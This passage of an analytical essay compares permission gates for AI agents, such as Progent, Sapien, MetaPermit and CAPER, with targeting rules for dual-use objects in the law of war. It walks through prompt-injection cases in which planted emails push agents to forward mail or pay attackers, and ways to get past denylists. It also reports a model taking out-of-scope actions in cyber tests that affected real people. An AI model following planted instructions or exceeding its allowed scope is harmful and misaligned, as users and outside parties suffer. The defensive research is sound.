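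The test environments were supposed to have no internet connection, a fixed limit that requires no judgment from the agent. But the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

Repairing the barrier would not improve the model's judgment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

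The fault in the barrier would also have been easier to find than the fault in the models' judgment. A tester can check a barrier by trying to connect through it before the exercise begins, and Anthropic lists this among the precautions that would have helped expose the problem sooner. The company tested its models' judgment before releasing them, but those tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

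## Rules written for one task and then enforced mechanically

A tester can check a fixed policy in advance, but a policy that suits one task may be wrong for the next. Suppose an agent manages a user's email and can send money from her bank account. If she asks it to refund the person who paid her last week, it has to make a payment. If she asks for a summary of her inbox, any payment is unauthorized and was probably prompted by text a stranger planted in an email. A fixed policy that forbids payments would prevent the refund, but one that allows them would leave her exposed to theft while the agent summarizes her inbox.

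Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use this example to argue for a separate policy for each task. A model reads the request and uses its judgment to write the policy, and ordinary code then checks every tool call against it. Planted text cannot influence these checks.

### Judging the request instead of each action

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents a system of this kind called Conseca. Before the agent starts, a model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer has marked as trusted. The model then writes a policy that states, for each tool, whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and why. In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses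 at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting email.

The policy writer never sees the emails, so an attacker cannot influence it through them. But the developer has to decide what to trust. The prototype trusted file names and email addresses, and an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in her urgent emails.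 One planted email isn't enough to estimate a miss rate, but the result shows that Conseca can allow an action in one task and block it in another.

The exception also shows a weakness in Conseca. If a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, Conseca has to write the policy before anything has read the email.

### Letting the policy change

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change during the task. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools with particular arguments, and the code blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's weekly to-do email.

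1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy-writing model proposes adding tools for reading email, looking up the account and posting to Slack.
3. The lookup shows that the account is called "alice", so the model restricts posting to that account.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this fools the model, it proposes adding the tool for sending email.

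Before any change takes effect, a program called an SMT solver compares the two policies. Such programs work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and an expansion otherwise. Replacing one permitted recipient with another is therefore an expansion, because it allows a call that the old policy blocked. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions to an approver, which can be a person or a setting. In the example, steps 2 and 4 propose expansions and step 3 a narrowing.

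Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the software approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the results measure how well the policy-writing model does when nobody checks its expansions. When the first policy stayed fixed throughout, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. None did when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

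### Deciding more in advance

A model that writes a new policy for every request may write different policies for similar requests. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness set to zero. The policies' average similarity was only about 0.76, with 0.91 for structure and 0.60 for meaning. Two different policies can both be safe, so these scores measure inconsistency, not error, but the inconsistency makes a user's protection harder to predict.

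CSAgent generates its policies while developers are still building the application. For each function, a model predicts the purposes a user might have for it and writes separate conditions for each one. If the purpose is to clear out temporary files, the agent can delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the purpose is to delete a particular file, the user must have mentioned that file. When a request arrives, a model picks the purpose that fits and code checks the conditions. Developers can inspect the policies beforehand, and any correction they make benefits every user. In tests on three benchmarks, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks but reduced usefulness by 9.33%. However, a model still has to recognise the purpose of each request, and some requests will have a purpose that was not predicted during development.

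Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use the same rules for every task. For each tool call, a model answers five multiple-choice questions:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Is the action risky?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the request justify the arguments?

Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision and deny any combination of answers they don't cover. Suppose Alice asks the agent to refund Bob, and a note planted in her transaction history tells it to send $1,500 to Eve. The payment tool serves Alice's goal, but nothing in her request justifies paying Eve, so the rules deny the call.

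With the model Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate from 26.5% to zero across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 62.4% to 50.1%. Completion fell much further on AgentDyn's shopping tasks, from 45.1% to 9.3%.

Ma and colleagues also repeated 50 decisions 20 times each with another model, MiniMax-M2.7. MetaPermit reached the same decision every time in 42% of cases, compared with 32% when the model just answered "allow" or "deny", a difference of only five cases. All five of the model's answers under MetaPermit stayed the same in just 6% of cases, so the fixed rules did prevent some of the variation in answers from changing the decision. The decision still changed at least once in 58% of cases, which is a lot for a system built around fixed rules.

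### Keeping track of what the agent has done

A policy that checks each call separately is still hard to write for the refund, because the writer doesn't know whom to repay, or how much, until the agent has read the list of transactions. If the policy allows all payments, an attacker who takes control of the agent can send any amount to anyone.

Sapien, built by Tiffany and colleagues, solves this by specifying the order of tool calls and using earlier results to limit later ones. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to someone who paid the user in the past week, and only the amount that person paid. CaMeL also tracks where data came from, but it follows one fixed program, while a Sapien policy can allow several ways to reach the same goal.

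Some conditions are hard to express in code, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document. A Sapien policy can have a second model check them. If planted text causes that model to judge wrongly, the code still limits who may receive the email and how many emails the agent may send.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

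| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on each of four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks on one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and its attacks use tools that the user's task needs, so a list of permitted tools offers little protection. These figures are not comparable with MetaPermit's zero successful attacks, because many attacks in an ordinary test fail when the agent ignores the planted text, and this test does not count those failures in a defence's favour.

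With Sapien's policies, agents finished only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without a policy. But writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time on these short tasks. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy.

### When the policy writer is wrong

In all these designs, a model can make mistakes, and the code will then enforce them. One Sapien policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", which the database listed as "London Luxury". Other policies were broader than necessary, for example letting the agent change any file in a folder when the task involved only one. Overly broad policies made possible 16% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out on Toolathlon.

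Defenders reply that writing a policy is easier than carrying out the task, because the policy writer interprets a single request and can do so before any outsider can mislead it. *ToolFence* (2026) also writes its policy before the agent sees any outside content. This protects the policy writer from attackers, but the writer can still misunderstand the user.

Software can also check the draft. In *ActGov* (2026), a model only proposes rules, and a solver checks them for conflicts and gaps. The system also uses records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict, and records of successful attacks to find missing ones. A solver can show that the rules satisfy a stated requirement, such as never sending data because of planted text, but it cannot determine which of two people named Bob in her inbox the user meant.

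An overly strict policy does less harm if the agent can find another way to do the job. On Toolathlon, agents needed at most one retry to resolve 84% of the calls Sapien blocked. On AgentDojo, only 31% of blocked calls were followed by an allowed one, because the policy had usually blocked the action the task required.

### Tasks that change midway

Some tasks cannot have a tight policy at the start. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to invite a new coworker to Slack and add her to the right channels, using details in a message from Bob. The best policy would name the coworker and the channels, but the policy writer knows neither until the agent has read the message. The writer must therefore either start with a loose policy or change the policy later.

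In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how well defences handle such changes. All 60 tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it works, and include helpful instructions from third parties as well as planted ones. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of the tasks and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. Progent reduced successful attacks to 1.7%, but the agent then completed only 6.7% of the tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Progent lowered completion less, from 51.7% to 25.0%. Li and colleagues found that Progent's mistakes about which tools to allow built up over long tasks until it blocked almost everything useful.

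DRIFT, which writes constraints at the start and has a model review departures from them, did better, completing 30.0% of AgentDyn's tasks with GPT-4o. *DRIFT* (2025) had earlier reported a completion rate of 17.8% on the six AgentDojo tasks that need replanning, against 25.7% for an undefended agent and zero for CaMeL. Hao Li is the first author of both DRIFT and AgentDyn, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

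### Narrow freely, widen with consent

If new information can change the policy, an attacker can try to change it by supplying some of that information. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for giving unfiltered tool results to the model that rewrites its policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that hostile results could lead the model to relax the policy's rules.

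Progent's solver addresses this criticism. Planted text may fool the model into proposing a broader policy, but the software will not apply it without the user's consent. Later information can still narrow the agent's permissions without consent. This is a good principle because a wrong narrowing usually blocks a legitimate action, while a wrong widening can let an attack through.

It protects the user only if the last approved policy was reasonably tight. Suppose the policy lets the agent post to any Slack account, and a planted message says that the user's account is called "eve". The model may change the policy to allow posts only to Eve's account, and the solver will accept the change because it narrows the policy. The change adds no new permission, since the policy already allowed posts to Eve, but the agent can now post only to the wrong person.

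Other attacks work without changing the policy. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers, and the agent looks up the price online. If the policy names Joe as the recipient but sets no maximum amount, a false price on a web page can inflate the payment.

Consent is useful only if the person giving it can recognise a bad request. In Anthropic's study, the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands were answering prompts throughout their sessions. Progent prompts users much less often, which should help them pay attention. But the same email can lead to either a legitimate request to widen the policy or a malicious one, and a supplier's new account number may look equally plausible in both.

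Sapien sometimes treats the original request as consent. If a user tells the agent to complete the tasks on her to-do list at a given web address, Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in after the agent fetches the page. She doesn't have to approve each task, but anyone who can edit the page can add permissions. That may be acceptable for a private list but is much riskier for a page that strangers can edit.

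### Two gates in series

A team can run a mechanical policy and a case-by-case judge in series, so that an action proceeds only if both allow it. The earlier example had 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The strict rule missed 5% of the harmful actions and blocked 5% of the harmless ones, while the judge's rates were 17% and 0.4%. If their errors are independent, the expected totals are

misses = 10 × 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.085

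false blocks = 990 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.996) ≈ 53

When an action must pass both a rule and a judge, a harmful action gets through only if both miss it, but a harmless one is stopped if either blocks it. If their errors overlap fully, the judge misses every harmful action that the rule misses, so adding the judge doesn't stop any more of them.

| Arrangement | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule alone | 0.5 | 49.5 |
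| Judge alone | 1.7 | 4 |
| Both must allow, independent errors | 0.085 | 53 |
| Both must allow, fully overlapping errors | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Judge reviews only what the rule would block, independent errors | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The last row describes an ask-list, where the judge can overrule the rule. If the rule's and the judge's errors are independent, the strict rule alone is never the best choice. The ask-list is best when a miss is less than about 9 times as bad as a false block, the judge alone is best between about 9 and about 30 times, and requiring approval from both is best above that.

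Adding the judge to the strict rule creates at most four more false blocks per 1,000 actions, however much their errors overlap. The benefit depends heavily on that overlap, because the judge might catch all of the rule's misses or none of them. A team choosing a second gate should therefore give more weight to how many of the first gate's misses it catches than to its overall miss rate.

The failures of real gates seem to overlap somewhat. In Anthropic's tester study, people were worse at spotting the dangerous commands that the reviewing model had missed. Shi and colleagues report similar signs of overlap between Progent and models that already resist planted instructions. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks to about one fortieth of their previous level. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks by itself, Progent reduced the success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, or to about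 one fourteenth. The attacks that got past Claude Sonnet 4 were apparently harder for Progent to stop too, though such small percentages represent only a handful of attacks.

Two models that read the same vague request are likely to make the same mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong job when two jobs have similar names. Asking the user would supply the missing information, which the second gate would lack even if it used a different company's model.

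A policy like Sapien's would benefit from a second check by a judge that reads the content of outgoing messages and files. More than four fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on distinctions of meaning that code could not check, usually in text the agent produced. The judge might overlook a wrong account number, but the code can check account numbers against the transaction list.

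## Objects and commands with both harmless and harmful uses

Code can check an account number against a record of the correct one, but there is usually no record of who depends on a power station or what a script will do when it runs. Power stations and scripts are dual-use, meaning they have both harmless and harmful uses, or civilian and military ones. Dual-use things are the hardest case for category permissions because the deciding fact is not a property of the object. An engineer could measure everything about a transformer without learning whether the factory it supplies makes tractors or shells.

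Some dual-use objects alternate between their uses. A requisitioned truck may carry soldiers on one trip and refugees on another, and a good enough observer could tell which. A power grid, however, supplies an army and a city at the same time, so even someone who knew exactly where its electricity went would have to decide how much harm to the city was acceptable.

### No dual-use class in the law of war

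Export controls have a dual-use category because officials have to license a kind of product before anyone knows how a buyer will use it, but the law of war has no such category. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu call the term misleading because an object is either a military objective or a civilian object, and continued civilian use does not keep it civilian. Schmitt's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026) explains that a railway or a bridge becomes a lawful target only if it meets the two-part test of Article 52(2).

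If the object fails the test, nobody may attack it, however little harm an attack would do. If it passes, the attacker must apply the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack when the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule sets no ratio, so one attack might be lawful and another unlawful even if both are expected to kill the same number of civilians.

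### A power grid in two steps

Suppose an electrical substation powers a railway that carries ammunition to the front. It also powers a city of 200,000 people, including a hospital and the water pumps.

1. **Is the substation a military objective?** The railway's use of its power contributes to military action. If the trains would stop for three days just before an enemy offensive, destroying the substation also offers a definite advantage. But if the enemy has enough diesel locomotives to keep the ammunition moving, there may be no such advantage, and the substation stays civilian.
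2. **Would the civilian harm be excessive?** In summer, with a week of generator fuel at the hospital, the attacker might expect little more than inconvenience. In January, when the heating depends on the same supply, people might die of cold. The attacker must also look for a less harmful method, such as hitting the equipment that feeds only the railway.

The first step covers only this substation. The attacker can't declare the whole grid a military objective just because one part of it serves the army.

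States also disagree about what to count in the second step. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the United States and Israel hold that when nobody can strike one part of an object without damaging the rest, the whole object is military, and damage to its civilian parts does not count. The ICRC would count that damage. On either view, the attacker must consider deaths, injuries and physical damage that foreseeably follow elsewhere, such as deaths in a hospital without power. Inconvenience does not count, and it is unsettled whether a loss of service counts when it causes no physical harm.

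Judges at the International Criminal Court went through both steps when they considered Russian strikes on Ukraine's power grid. According to the court's statement in the case of the Russian general Valery Gerasimov, quoted by Newsday, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed at civilian objects. For any installations that did qualify as military objectives, they found that the expected civilian harm would have been "clearly excessive" compared with the anticipated advantage. "Reasonable grounds" is the standard for an arrest warrant, not a conviction, and Russia rejects the court's jurisdiction.

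### Objects that sustain a war

The dispute over raw cotton, which paid for the Confederacy's weapons, continues today over oil and electricity. The US Law of War Manual treats economic objects in war-supporting or war-sustaining industries, such as power stations and oil refineries, as military objectives. It states that an object's contribution to military action need not be direct or proximate. An ICRC commentary interprets "military action" more narrowly, so that merely sustaining the economy behind the fighting is not enough.

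A refinery that makes fuel for tanks may qualify on either reading. The two readings give different answers when the refinery exports all its fuel and the government spends the resulting taxes on missiles. Supporters of the American view argue that destroying the revenue can weaken an army as surely as destroying the missiles. Critics reply, as Dinstein did about cotton, that almost any business would then qualify, and they seem right about that. If a belligerent accepted the American argument, proportionality would be almost the only rule protecting its enemy's economy. If it also followed the American view of indivisible objects, it would not count the loss of the refinery itself as civilian harm.

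Ukraine's attacks on Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, show how an argument about dual-use objects can be extended to a company. Ukrainian drones struck more than twenty of its warehouses between mid-July and late August 2026. The first wave killed eight employees and injured more than 70. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied drone components and navigation equipment to the Russian military, but he also described the strikes as part of a campaign of "long-range sanctions".

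Davit Khachatryan argues in *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that the two descriptions are very different legally, because sanctions apply to companies and Article 52(2) applies to objects. A warehouse through which drone parts are passing to the army meets the condition of use, but one full of electronics that any customer can order does not, even if some customers are soldiers. Evidence about twenty warehouses can inform a judgment about the next, but Wildberries reportedly has about 200 major facilities, and Khachatryan thinks generalising to all of them would require strong, current evidence. Permission to target any warehouse owned by Wildberries would be a category permission of the kind that the law does not recognise, though it is attractive because ownership is public information, unlike a warehouse's contents.

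### Data centres as targets

Data centres have the same problem, but it is harder to see, because one building can store military intelligence and run a city's banking apps on neighbouring machines. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike in Bahrain soon afterwards damaged a third, possibly by accident. Customers in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery services. *Clouds of war* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2026) calls the attacks the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centres in a military operation.

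According to Just Security's legal analysis, the strikes on the data centres were unlawful attacks on civilian objects unless any of Iran's enemies were using those particular buildings for military purposes or were almost certain to do so. No public evidence showed that they were, and the United States normally requires its contractors to keep government data on American territory or military premises. If there was such use, the buildings were military objectives and the strikes' lawfulness would depend on proportionality, but too few facts were public to reach a verdict. Iranian state television had claimed that the aim was to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy. That could not justify an attack, because the attacker has to establish an object's status before striking it.

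Alcala and Nasu take a broader view, based on purpose. They argue that a data centre may qualify as a military objective even if no armed force is using it, and that a contract providing for military use can be enough evidence of what the enemy intends. The Just Security article argues that the test is whether the building itself serves the military, not whether the company has military contracts. Amazon has contracts with the US military and data centres in many countries, so this disagreement could decide the status of many buildings. The narrower view fits the text better, since Article 52(2) refers to an object's purpose and not to its owner's business.

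The two analyses also differ on what follows if copies of the military data exist elsewhere. Alcala and Nasu think that destroying one server might then not offer the required advantage, so the server would remain civilian. In Just Security's analysis, the advantage is still definite but small, so the civilian harm is more likely to be excessive. An attacker could reach the same decision under either analysis, but only Just Security's depends on how many civilians use the building.

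Other data centres came under attack later in the year. SMEX, a digital rights group, relays reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. In September Russia began hitting data centres in Kyiv. According to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026), the Russian Defence Ministry said the centres processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. One centre's operator kept all its services running from backup sites, while damage to another interrupted several television channels. In October Ukrainian drones hit the largest data centre of the Russian technology company Yandex, as Xinhua reported in *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Russia's justification is at least the right kind of claim,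 because it concerns how the centres were used, but a general statement about data centres does not establish what was on the machines in any one building.

Armed forces can reduce the problem by separating military from civilian uses. Just Security mentions South Korea's dedicated defence data centre and the self-contained modular centres that Amazon offers the US Department of Defense. An attack on such a site is less likely to cut off a hospital. The law requires defenders to take this kind of precaution where feasible, though some governments argue that only the big commercial providers have the computing power they need.

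### Language models choosing targets

Armed forces are also testing language models as planning aids, which raises the question of how these models treat dual-use objects. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, one model played all six countries. Each country chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, over 14 turns. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets (a bridge, a telecom hub, a power facility, a port and a railway station) and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

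| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

If the countries had picked targets at random, a simulation would have averaged 42 strikes each on civilian and dual-use targets. The models therefore avoided both, but they avoided civilian targets much more strongly. LLaMA and Gemini, at least, struck civilian targets at different rates, while the models' dual-use rates were statistically indistinguishable. One possible explanation is that a label such as "refugee camp" is enough to mark a target as off limits, and some models follow it more consistently than others, while the label "power facility" doesn't determine whether a strike is acceptable.

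Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target an estimated number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks on similar places. A power facility counted as 10 deaths and a hospital as 210. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models moved towards more harmful kinds of target as the crisis went on.

The dual-use counts don't measure unlawful attacks, because the study classifies targets by type and does not apply the two-part test to each strike. Drinkall treats dual-use strikes as a legal grey zone. The study had no human comparison group, and all three models are now old. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The civilian strikes are harder to excuse, but even those results are better evidence of differences between models than of what any of them would recommend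 in a real war.

### The same command in two projects

Programmers use a tool called make to build software. The command "make clean" is supposed to delete temporary files so that the next build starts afresh, but each project defines what "clean" does in its own file, called a Makefile. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes this command. It deletes a folder of build products that the computer can recreate in one project, but deletes the source code and the record of all past versions in the other.

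An interpreter such as Python raises the same difficulty. In another of their examples, an agent runs "check-deps.py", a script that came with the project. Its name suggests that it checks for missing software, but it also reads a file of passwords and tries to contact outside servers. Neither the user's request nor the command shows this.

No list can classify "make clean" correctly in both projects, just as with the command to delete a folder called "build". A model that reads only the command and the conversation has the same problem, because cleaning up is reasonable in both projects.

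### Running the command before judging it

Wu and colleagues built a permission gate called CAPER that gives the judge a different kind of information. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a shell command. The software saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox.
2. The command runs in the sandbox, with no network access, while the software records what it does. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
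3. The software condenses the record into a short report of consequences: files changed, attempts to connect to other computers, text printed, and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files it includes what changed inside them.
4. A model receives the report together with the user's request, the conversation and the command, and decides whether the effects are within what the user asked for.
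5. If it allows the command, the software keeps the result and shows the agent the output. If it blocks the command, the software restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The report is necessary because a full recording is much larger. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full recording. The process is also fairly fast. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command, and a typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same model took without the report.

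To test the gate, Wu and colleagues made 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects. In each task, the user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as deploying a website, by running a particular tool. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user never mentioned. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program, which is hard to read. Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and other files but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin's command is always a mistake.

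| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| YoloFS (shows the agent its changes afterwards) | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (model) | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (model) | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for doubtful cases) | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (model) | 94.1% | 8.8% |

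Qwen3Guard blocked no commands, so it blocked no twins. TS-Guard did worse than having no gate. It blocked 38.9% of all commands but stopped the harmful command in only 8.8% of the tasks, so it may have prevented the agent from inspecting the tools first. Auto mode ran with an OpenAI model as its judge, so its figure does not describe the product exactly as Anthropic ships it. But when CAPER replaced the built-in judge inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

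YoloFS also observes what a command does, but leaves it to the agent to undo any damage. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Observing a command's effects therefore did not reliably prevent harm when the agent that had proposed the command was the only judge of them.

### More conversation or more evidence

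Wu and colleagues then varied what CAPER's judge could see, keeping the model the same.

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects only | 1.0% | 0.0% |

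When the judge read the conversation, it prevented more harm but also blocked more of the matching harmless cases. Using observed effects reduced both missed harms and false blocks, so there was no need to trade one against the other.

A model predicted what each command would do by reading the command and the files it referred to. With these predictions, the judge caught nearly all the harm but still blocked most of the twins. It blocked every twin with a compiled tool, which the predicting model couldn't read. But it also blocked 46.2% of the twins whose tool was a plain script, so unreadable code explains only part of the problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that predictions leave the judge uncertain, and that it tends to refuse when uncertain.

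The test design partly explains this result. The twins share a request and a command, so the conversation could help only if the agent happened to have opened the tool beforehand. The hidden harm was also always damage to a file the user had not mentioned, so the judge never had to work out whether the user wanted it. That may be why the judge did best without the conversation. With real requests, the judge may need to know what the user wanted. When two jobs have nearly identical names, as in the tests by Ji and colleagues, an effects report can show which job stopped but not which one the user meant. A user may also have asked for source code to be deleted. With evidence of effects, the judge no longer has to guess what a command does, but it still needs the conversation to know whether the user wanted those effects.

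CAPER's advantage was smaller on SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks with more varied harms, such as leaked passwords and weakened security settings. With CAPER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the six other systems and 19.7% with no gate. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks, down from 57.4% with no gate. These figures use Wu and colleagues' corrected version of SABER's scoring, but CAPER also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0%.

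The samples are modest, and each system attempted each task once. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.0% to 14.7% for CAPER's 7.8% harm rate, and from 0.2% to 5.3% for its false blocks. The first range is still far from the other systems' harm rates, and the second is far from the 61.8% of twins that the same judge blocked without the report. Good evidence was not enough when the judge was a weaker model. Observed effects cut that model's false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

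In one of the tasks, a deployment tool copied a website to its destination but also overwrote a source file, so the command was both useful and harmful. CAPER blocked it and explained why, and the agent then copied the files itself without the tool. Similarly, an attacker might hit only the railway's equipment instead of the shared substation, to get the wanted effect without the unwanted one.

### Effects that nobody can take back

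CAPER can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. It can't undo a sent message, a payment, or a change to a database on another company's server. For this reason, the gate runs commands without a network, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a working version should send outgoing traffic to a recording program that returns placeholder answers. The judge would then see that a command tried to send something, but not what would have happened next. For the push of private code, the report might show an attempt to contact the code-hosting service, but probably not whether the repository there is public.

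A single run can also be unrepresentative. If a tool behaves differently at the end of the month, a trial on the 10th will not reveal it. This doesn't matter for the approved run, because CAPER keeps the result of the run that the judge examined and does not execute the command again, but it does matter when the command leaves behind something that will run later. The gate also covers only shell commands, so if the agent edits a settings file directly, the harness around it has to judge the edit from the call alone.

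A commander cannot rehearse a strike and has to rely on predictions, such as estimates of the blast and the number of people in a building, or engineers' assessments of which districts would lose power. In the CAPER experiment, a judge with only predictions stopped nearly all the harm but refused most of the safe commands. A cautious commander may likewise have to leave lawful targets standing. Sometimes there is a less destructive option. For a shared data centre, an article in Just Security suggests a cyber operation, if one is feasible, that cuts off the military's access and leaves the building intact. Unlike a missile strike, the operation might be reversible if the intelligence turns out to be wrong.

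## Adversaries who know how permission is decided

Most of the errors described so far involved no opponent. An agent misread a request, or a planner trusted an old record. An adversary who knows how a gate decides can cause such errors deliberately, in three ways:

- They can reach the forbidden result through something the rule does not name. When NATO bombed Yugoslav barracks in Kosovo in 1999, the troops moved out and worked from industrial sites. An agent that may not use one deletion command can delete the same file with another program, and Chen and Lin found gaps like this in most of the denylists they tested.
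- They can hide inside a category that the rule permits or protects. A pilot who flew over Kosovo recalls, in an article from NDU Press (2019), seeing Serbian troops drive from village to village in civilian vehicles to carry out ethnic cleansing. NATO's rules of engagement put those vehicles off limits. A malicious script is equally safe under a rule that allows every Python command.
- They can corrupt the evidence a judge relies on, for example with a dummy rocket launcher or a false statement planted in an email.

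The first two methods exploit fixed categories. A well-informed judge could defeat both by asking what the factory, the vehicle or the script is being used for. But if a judge decides by the circumstances, an adversary has a reason to fake them. False evidence can also work against fixed rules, since a weapon that uses a target profile responds to any object that produces the right sensor readings. The ICRC warns that spoofing and other deceptive countermeasures make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

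### Decoys in Ukraine and Kosovo

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers. They could look just like real ones through a Russian drone's camera, and the drones sent the copies' positions to ships in the Black Sea. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the copies drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. That number comes from one side in the war, but an American diplomat also said Russia had claimed to hit more of the launchers than the United States had sent.

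A rule limiting strikes to objects that are military by nature would not have helped the Russians. Such a rule permits strikes on a rocket launcher standing in a field, so anyone who knows the rule knows to build a decoy that looks like one.

Decoys may have mattered less in Kosovo, though the evidence is disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by a former Air Force consultant, counts 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2%. NATO's figures for tanks and self-propelled guns, which The Independent reported, suggest a larger share. Of 181 reported strikes, NATO's investigators accepted 93 as hits on real vehicles and nine as hits on decoys. They set aside 19 as duplicate reports and could not confirm the other 60. Decoys therefore made up about 9% of the confirmed hits. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had hit decoys, the share would be 43%.

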